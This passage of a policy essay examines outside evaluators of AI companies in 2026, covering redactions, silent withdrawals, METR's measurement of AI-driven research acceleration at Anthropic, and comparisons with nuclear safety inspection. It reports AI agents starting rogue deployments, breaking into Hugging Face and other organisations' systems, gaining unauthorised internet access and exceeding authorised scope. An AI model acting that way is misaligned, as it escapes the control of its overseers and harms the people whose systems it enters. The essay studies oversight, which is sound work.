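| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | A summary only, with redactions | Could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information; attestation of what staff say | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |
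| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Redaction or anonymity for non-public information; silent exit | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant |

Because the rules vary so much, a reader needs to know which ones applied to a given report. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for this work, publishes a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. SecureBio disclosed its shortened test of Astra under AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If every evaluator documented its conditions this way, a reader could compare Apollo's position with Transluce's without seeing either contract. That would partly answer the complaint that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. It would not improve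 the terms, because AEF-1 does not bind companies, and an evaluator whose conditions fall short of the minimum can record the shortfall and continue.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In 2025 METR planned to assess AI developers one at a time and combine the results into regular public reports on the whole industry. Its pilot, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially in the months after the report.

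METR first wrote a private report for each participant. The participants then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft to notify them and made minor edits in response to their comments. No company could veto the report. This made METR more independent than it had been under some earlier arrangements, when it needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

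Participating companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag these individually.

METR had been more specific about an earlier report. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions. A list like this lets readers judge whether the missing material sounds important. A list for each of four companies might also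 have shown which one had removed the most, and METR was trying not to invite comparisons between them.

METR also limited what it published. It says it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this led it to set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Dropping unsupported claims is ordinary good editing, but relevance is harder to judge on other people's behalf. A detail that hardly affects an estimate of industry-wide risk might matter to a customer choosing between Claude and Gemini. METR stands by its conclusions, and its frankness about these pressures makes that easier to believe.

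Two months after the report was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its general warning had been sensible, but because the report was designed to avoid comparisons, readers could learn little from it about which developer was most exposed.

### What Anthropic removed in November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic published METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a week later. The report concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the report's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

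According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages that drew on internal benchmark scores, figures on training and computing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic left METR free to share its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration of AI R&D, so readers who want to know whether it will continue must rely mainly on METR's word.

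Some evidence stayed in the report, notably an analysis of how fast benchmark scores had risen. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says that this table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. This is probably about as open as a reviewer can be about redactions when a company may redact anything that isn't public.

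Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said he thought Anthropic had made the right call and was still weighing the pros and cons.

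The safety argument is serious, since a rival could copy a research method described in METR's report. But a company that cared only about its commercial lead would redact the same passages, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month, which gave it another interest in the report's contents, though McCandlish did not mention this as a reason.

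Both motives for redaction weaken with time, because a method that gives an advantage in August may be common knowledge a year later. Anthropic could set an expiry date for each redaction, then publish the passage on that date or explain why it is still dangerous. It could also let a second evaluator or a government institute read the full text. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted version.

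Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR concedes, in a text that uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that the public therefore cannot easily assess the evidence, reconcile it with other sources or reach its own conclusions. It says people have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

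Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra, speaking only for herself, had explained the problem with this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A certificate is enough in a mature field such as drinking water testing, where everyone agrees on what the test measures, but when experts still disagree about the method, other researchers need the evidence to find the mistakes. Her argument seems right for a report whose own writers disagreed about how to interpret their data.

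The dispute also arises over the companies' own risk reports, which may exist in a public and a private version. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

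A doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's policy, so the wording mattered. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would have assumed a wider margin from the threshold. METR could point this out because it had read the private version. It had also read both versions of an earlier report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The November counterpart, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), describes all the redactions that were important to its conclusions.

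Redaction rules do not cover evidence that a company never includes in its report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on specific redactions, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the evidence behind its summaries. Reviewers could close this gap by asking, for each major claim, what evidence the company has and why the report leaves it out.

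The November assessment does not test the rules for METR's embedded team. McCandlish says the work began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The first embedded report will give a better idea of how narrow the categories are.

### What a silent exit hides

Meta-transparency only helps when a report is published. A silent exit lets a company leave an assessment without the public finding out. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR allowed this at any point before a company approved the release of its non-public information. Companies received their private reports before that approval, so a company could have read METR's assessment of it and then left. The published report names four participants, but readers cannot know whether other companies took part and left under these terms.

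An invented example shows how much information this can hide. Suppose 1,000 companies take part in an assessment and 20% have a serious safety problem. The inspection finds 70% of these problems and raises no false alarms. Half of the companies with bad findings leave, and 10% of the others leave for reasons such as cost or a change of management.

| | Problem found | Problem missed | No problem | Total |
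|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 140 | 60 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Left | 70 | 6 | 80 | 156 |
| Stayed | 70 | 54 | 720 | 844 |

Of the 156 companies that left, 76 (about 49%) have a serious problem. A reader who doesn't know that one of these companies took part has no reason to change the original estimate of 20%, which is less than half the actual risk. Of the 774 companies that stayed and got a clean report, 54 (about 7%) have a problem.

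A reader who knows that companies can leave silently can make a slightly better estimate. If another 1,000 companies with the same rate of problems never took part, 1,156 companies have no public report, and 276 of them, or about 24%, have a serious problem. This estimate is still far too low for the companies that left and now too high for those that never joined.

The 49% depends on companies with bad findings being much more likely to leave than the rest. If 30% of the others left, perhaps because the assessment took up too much staff time, the figure would fall to about 27%, and an exit would be weak evidence about safety. Nobody knows the real rates, and nobody can find out if companies leave silently.

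If the evaluator named the participants in advance, readers could see that a company had left and raise their estimate of the chance that it had a problem from 20% to 49%. A company with a clean result would then have a strong reason to stay, because readers would put that chance at about 7% if it stayed and 49% if it left. If only 2% of the companies without bad findings then left, and half of those with bad findings still did, about 82% of the companies that left would have a problem. Leaving would look more and more like an admission, so companies with bad findings would have less reason to leave.

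Some companies might refuse to join an assessment that names its participants, and an assessment with two named companies could be less useful than one with four that can leave without being named. METR offered companies the option to withdraw silently partly to protect its relationships with them. That concern was stronger in February 2026 than it is now. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since signed the White House Accord, which commits them to an external auditor or evaluator, so they would find it harder to justify keeping its identity secret.

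To notice that a report is missing, outsiders need to know who the assessor is, what report was promised and when it is due. OpenAI has named its four assessors, and Apollo has said that it will publish two reports, so outsiders could notice if one did not appear. Goodfire has promised only to publish what it learns as the work progresses. If it published nothing for a year, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had ended the work or Goodfire had found nothing worth reporting. METR tentatively planned to repeat its industry-wide assessment in late 2026. It could announce the participants and the publication date at the start and, if a company withdrew, publish the date of the withdrawal and any reason the company gave.

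## How an inspector without command can change a decision

Even a prompt and complete report has no effect on a model until someone with command acts on it. An inspector can try to get them to act in several ways, each depending on different people.

| What the inspector does | Who must then act | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the company's own report | The staff who wrote it | Access to the evidence, ideally before publication |
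| Reports to directors | A board safety committee | A direct line to the directors, and enough time before the release |
| Publishes | Executives under pressure from customers, investors or legislators | Freedom to publish, and readers who care about the finding |
| Shows that the company has met its own threshold | The executives who apply the policy | A threshold that someone can measure, with consequences attached |
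| Makes recommendations that the company must answer | Management, in public | A duty to reply by a deadline, and someone to check the reply |
| Refers the matter to an authority | A regulator, court or legislature | Permission to share the evidence, and an authority with the right powers |

A company can respond to an inspector by changing a document, a safeguard or a decision. If Anthropic corrects a figure in a risk report but still releases the model on the planned day, only the document has changed. METR's work at Anthropic is a good case for testing which of these an inspector can change, because METR reviewed several of the company's reports in 2026 and also spent eleven weeks working with its internal data.

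### Correcting the company's report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument using non-public material and found it inadequate. Part of the evidence was a survey of how employees used the models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

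METR also found that Anthropic's reasoning had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had evidence gathered after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

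Anthropic then planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review to reflect them. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. METR had followed a similar procedure with Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, reviewing the version of 11 February and then a revised document that Anthropic sent on 3 March (METR, 2026). In both cases METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised text. Publishing both reviews is good practice, because a reader who saw only the corrected report would not know that it had needed correcting.

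To get a report corrected, an outside reviewer needs little more than access to the evidence and a company that dislikes being caught in an error. But Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so a better report could not have delayed its release. METR also had no reason to want a delay, since it agreed with the conclusion. Nobody can tell from this case what Anthropic would have done if METR had judged the model dangerous.

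METR's advice may have influenced Anthropic's next risk report. METR had recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators, measures that change before an acceleration shows up in finished models, and Anthropic relied on such indicators in August. But Anthropic had its own reasons to use them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

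### "Less than a factor of 2"

The August report covered events up to 15 July. Journalists could report only its public wording, "less than a factor of 2", not the less certain private estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic's research was significantly faster but that the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

METR's figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, and the uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than that.

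METR's disagreement with Anthropic was fairly narrow. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

METR could not have corrected the sentence before publication. It began work on 12 August, two days before the report came out, and published its review on 5 November, 83 days after the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an earlier review, but Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used it, and thought it should at least do so next time. If METR had seen the draft a month earlier, Anthropic could easily have changed "less than 2" to "roughly 2".

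### Eleven weeks on Anthropic's data

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR tried to determine whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it.

Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, staff surveys, and figures on staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. Its employees answered METR's questions on a predefined range of topics. Mowshowitz says that METR got most of what it asked for, though Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed people on the subject, collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR couldn't have done the job in eleven weeks without that help, but accepting it meant relying on the inspected company's experts to interpret the company's data.

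The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Confidence intervals like this one capture only the statistical uncertainty in a chosen method. METR therefore also judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if progress was really closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

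| Estimate of the acceleration | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's estimate from test scores, including newer unreleased models |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement |
| 1.4 | The philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the same scores |

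Anthropic had therefore already published a figure not far from METR's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's was higher because it included data from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which the report calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. An outsider with only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then carried on at the old rate, but access to the unreleased models made that much harder to argue.

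Ord's objection is the most serious. He points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this, he gets 1.4, which is within METR's wide range but below its confidence interval. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* includes a reply from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who says the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic had not redacted. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders have to take his reply on trust, whereas they can examine Ord's argument in full.

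Other checks support METR's result. METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, tests and sets of models, and nearly always got a figure of about two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result with public data but ended up convinced by it. METR's team had also not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

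According to METR's list of caveats, which uncutnews reprints in German, its estimate might be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to mark, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It might be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes understated real-world effects.

Finding the cause was harder than measuring the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, employees said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence,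 because people had put little effort into their answers and individual speed is not the same as company speed.

A rough calculation suggests that 12 is at least possible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, treats a model's ability as the product of the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If each normally supplies half of progress, and total progress doubles while computing grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

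Better methods require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement requires work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Her result is close to the employees' answer, but it depends on simple assumptions, and two rough estimates could agree by chance.

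METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

### What publication changed

METR's report changed several experts' minds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but he now says he was seriously wrong, according to 80,000 Hours. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report in the coming weeks on the pace of progress, Anthropic's standing under its policy and new safety measures.

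Anthropic's product plans do not seem to have changed. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The next day it set a price range for its first public sale of shares, which could raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and existing shareholders. METR had not asked Anthropic to withhold the models, so the release did not go against METR's findings.

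Publishing an inspector's findings puts pressure on a company when readers can punish it for bad news. A food inspector's report of rats in a kitchen drives customers away. METR found that Anthropic's products were improving twice as fast as before, which might worry a safety researcher but encourage an investor. Legislators are probably a more useful audience for this kind of finding, but to put pressure on the company they would have to pass a law or demand the redacted evidence.

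### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

METR's evidence also bore on Anthropic's own policy, which includes a test for a doubled pace of progress. Zinner explains that Anthropic may either observe the doubling or expect it. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

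METR's findings meet most of this test, but the choice of baseline makes the result uncertain. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, double that rate could still be less than twice the company's fastest earlier pace. Cotra compared METR's public report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, in documents it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares.

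| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus and warns that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 29 October | METR finishes its assessment |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends the filing to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admits that it has recognised an acceleration late in the past |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
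| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 and writes in its system card that this model doesn't meet the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic amends the filing again and declares that it has met the threshold |

The two November judgements are compatible because Anthropic rated only Mythos 5.2 but based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

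The timing suggests that METR helped cause the declaration. Four days after METR finished, Anthropic first wrote that the threshold might be imminent, and five days after METR published, Anthropic declared it met. METR had also measured the overall rate of progress, one of the two grounds Anthropic gave for the declaration. But Anthropic already had the data, and its private August estimate was already close to two. It also had a legal reason to be careful, because American law makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions in a filing like its S-1. The SEC's staff may also have asked for changes. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that companies often revise their filings after the regulator comments on them, though some revisions reflect new events or management's own choices. METR probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep writing "less than 2", but the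 public record doesn't show how much of the change was due to METR and how much to legal pressure.

It is sensible to base a warning on an expected acceleration, because by the time the acceleration is visible in finished models, the research behind it is already over. But an expectation is difficult to check. Zinner notes that METR's redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

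The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy instead describes plans for this stage:

- It would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees and models.
- It would carry out ambitious research on security.
- It would assess models systematically for misalignment, including by studying their inner workings.
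- It would try to make its own staff better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

80,000 Hours points out that Anthropic had planned to have serious security and monitoring measures in place by the time it reached the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's embedded team could usefully ask which of the planned measures already work.

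A company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when little happens as a result. If the policy had still required Anthropic to stop training at such a point, admitting that it had doubled its pace could have cost it billions of dollars during a share sale, and METR would have met much more resistance over the difference between 1.97 and 2. The weaker rule probably made it easier for Anthropic to be honest, but it also reduced the practical effect of METR's finding. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the founders did tell investors that safe development might require them to moderate the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

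### Directors who can order a delay

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Transluce has a direct route to its members.

Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception miss a common kind of lying, and OpenAI plans to release a model that passed them. Transluce sends its findings to the committee. Before the launch, the directors have to understand the findings, ask OpenAI's staff for a response, judge who is right and require a delay. Part-time directors without their own technical staff would struggle to do this in a week. They could ask for a short delay to get more information, which is easier to justify than concluding that the model is unsafe. Zico Kolter testified that such requests have delayed some models.

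The committee's two formal requests for a delay are the clearest public evidence that directors can change a release decision at OpenAI. It isn't clear that an outside evaluator's findings prompted either request. The committee could, without exposing secrets, publish how many outside findings it received each year and how often they led it to ask for a delay.

This channel is less suited to training, because a committee can't meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's teams have to explain an alarm. The committee could still decide whether to restart a halted run, and an outside finding about the cause would be useful then.

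Anthropic's directors are further from an inspector's findings, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to stop a release. The Trust would elect a majority of the board after the share sale. Observer reports that the seven founders would hold a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. A finding that worried the Trust but not the founders might therefore not change the company's decision.

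### Replies and referrals

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly promised to answer every recommendation an evaluator makes. METR's February recommendations were specific enough to answer one by one. METR asked Anthropic to survey more people, offer finer answer options, change the framing and report other evidence. In October, METR was again working with staff surveys it considered weak, including the informal Slack polls, though these may not be the surveys it had asked Anthropic to improve. If Anthropic had been required to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, as the US Secretary of Energy must do with recommendations from the safety board for nuclear defence sites, readers would know what it had decided.

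Inspectors also need to check the company's response to their findings. OpenAI answered the findings of the summer pilot with patches that METR and Redwood had not verified. A short return visit a month later would have settled whether the patches worked.

An inspector could also take a finding to someone who can give orders. In Europe, the finding could prompt the Commission to use its powers under the AI Act. In California, developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so Anthropic's declaration could give the attorney general a reason to ask whether it is carrying out its plans, though Anthropic could reply that some of those plans are only aims.

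The SEC can hold up a company's share sale because the sale cannot go ahead until the registration takes effect. It can use that power to get the company to describe a risk properly, but it has no authority to slow a training run. A regulator that can give orders may therefore have no authority over the safety decision itself.

Evaluators also need permission to pass on what they have seen. If a contract keeps METR's evidence confidential, METR can give a regulator only what is already in its public report. Future contracts could allow disclosure to named authorities that are bound to keep commercial secrets. Companies would probably resist this, since they would be less comfortable giving access to an evaluator who might contact a regulator. A regulator or legislature could also use its own powers to obtain the evidence, as Mowshowitz wants Congress to do with METR's full report.

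### What stopped work in 2026

Companies did stop work on several occasions in 2026, so it is possible to ask what made them do it.

| Decision | Apparent cause | Role of outside inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, by 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Present at OpenAI during the same weeks; no public sign that they prompted it |
| OpenAI holds back many Astra workloads, August | OpenAI's judgement that Astra might have reached Critical cyber ability | None known |
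| Anthropic suspends outside cyber evaluations and riskier training, August | Apparently its discovery that Claude models had entered other organisations' systems | None known |
| OpenAI halts work on its most capable models for eleven days, September | A model in training gained limited internet access | None known |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | None known |

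The August pause is the hardest to attribute. It began by about 4 August, around the time of both the break-in investigation and METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot. Either outside team might have said something that influenced OpenAI. But the break-in was a sufficient reason to pause, and the investigators' report did not come out until 26 August, after training had resumed.

Anthropic announced its suspension in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing the breaches. The order of events suggests that the breaches caused the suspension. METR investigated the incidents later.

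The shelved release had a different kind of cause. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's staff could act on that evidence before any customer had the model, but an outside evaluator would have needed the same access at the same time.

Incidents have some advantages over an evaluator's report in changing a company's decision. Once a model has escaped a test environment, nobody has to estimate whether it could, and the company already faces angry victims and journalists. An evaluator often reports a probability weeks later, when the company has already moved on from the model.

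Still, these decisions are a poor test of embedded evaluation, because the companies made all of them before METR's employee-like access began in October and before OpenAI signed its agreements in November. Few outsiders could have prompted a pause. The clearest operational change outsiders brought about in this period was probably OpenAI's reported patching of its safeguards after the summer pilot.

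## What inspection has changed in other industries

Evaluators with employee-like access have worked inside an AI company only since October 2026, so it is too early to measure whether they make it safer. Other industries have much longer records. Inspectors have been based at American nuclear plants since the 1970s, and economists have compared closely inspected banks and factories with similar ones inspected less closely. The closely inspected firms generally took fewer risks or injured fewer workers, without a noticeable loss of profits or jobs. But the inspectors in those studies could order changes themselves or worked for an authority that could. The older body most like METR, a safety board for nuclear weapons sites, can only recommend changes, and its effect is much harder to measure.

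### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses America's civil reactors, used to inspect them mainly from regional offices. An early NRC staff paper acknowledged that inspectors had to "place considerable confidence in records" because they had little time on site to check the work themselves. An AI evaluator who only reads a company's risk report is in much the same position.

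In a two-year trial that began in 1974, two inspectors moved close to the nuclear plants they inspected and covered two sites each. Staff concluded that this made better use of the inspectors' time, and in 1978 the NRC began placing resident inspectors at 20 sites. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the accident sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector. *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a plan for 174 resident inspectors by the end of fiscal year 1981.

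Today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each nuclear plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. METR probably has more people at Anthropic than the NRC has residents at a typical plant. But the residents can call on specialists from regional offices and headquarters, and a reactor changes much more slowly than an AI model.

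Federal regulations require a nuclear plant's owner to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation rules, and to provide them with a free office. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. METR has a similar arrangement at Anthropic, with laptops and desks, but Anthropic would be breaking an agreement rather than federal law if it shut METR out.

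Plant employees can also take safety allegations directly to a resident inspector. At OpenAI, evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved.

Resident inspectors usually live in the same community as the people they inspect, which might make them reluctant to criticise those people. NRC (1997) staff said objectivity had been one of the programme's main concerns from the beginning. Inspectors must disclose existing relationships with plant staff and may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. Apollo's term at OpenAI is only four months, so its staff will probably leave before they grow too comfortable, but perhaps also before they know the systems well.

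The NRC says its resident inspectors have "directly contributed to plant safety" over 50 years (NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*). This is plausible but hard to test, because the programme reached every operating site within about three years, leaving no plants without resident inspectors for comparison.

The best-known failure of US nuclear inspection came to light in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. During repairs, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. GAO reported in 2004 that the inspectors had seen boric acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors but had not known that these could be signs of a serious problem, so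 they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised it.

The NRC had also been slow to use its power. In the autumn of 2001, its staff were worried about cracks found in similar reactors and drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse for inspection by 31 December. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

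An evaluator at an AI company could make the residents' mistake more easily, because nobody has decades of experience with what the early signs of a dangerous model look like. Confidentiality could make the problem worse if it kept METR's team at Anthropic from describing something odd to specialists elsewhere in METR who might have recognised the danger.

### A safety board that can only recommend

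The US Department of Energy runs the sites that build and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Energy both operates and regulates these sites, as Sosson (2026), a department official, explains in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. AI companies have a similar double role when they decide whether their own models have crossed their own thresholds.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had weakened public trust in nuclear safety and lawmakers had come to doubt that the department could ensure safe operation without outside oversight. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), it has about 110 staff to oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and stations resident inspectors at five of them. The board cannot make rules or impose penalties.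 Its advantages over an AI evaluator are all written into law:

- The department and its contractors must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary.
- The board publishes its recommendations, and the Secretary must answer them in writing.
- It reports every year to congressional committees on its recommendations and on unresolved safety problems.

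The board also puts its residents' weekly reports on its website. Two cases show how it uses its rights. In January 2024 it recommended that the department address weaknesses in the safety rules for moving radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory. The site had not analysed some possible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. At a planned plutonium plant at Savannah River, the designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before any radiation reached them. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium facilities did not assume this, and it required a written report and a briefing. An AI evaluator could question a similar assumption in a company's safety case, for example that staff would notice a model misbehaving in time to stop it.

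The board sent 20 letters with technical reports in fiscal year 2024, and ten of them required the department to report back. These figures measure the board's activity, not how many accidents it prevented. Serious accidents at the sites are rare, so even a useful board would barely change the accident statistics. Evaluators who try to prevent AI catastrophes will have the same difficulty showing their effect.

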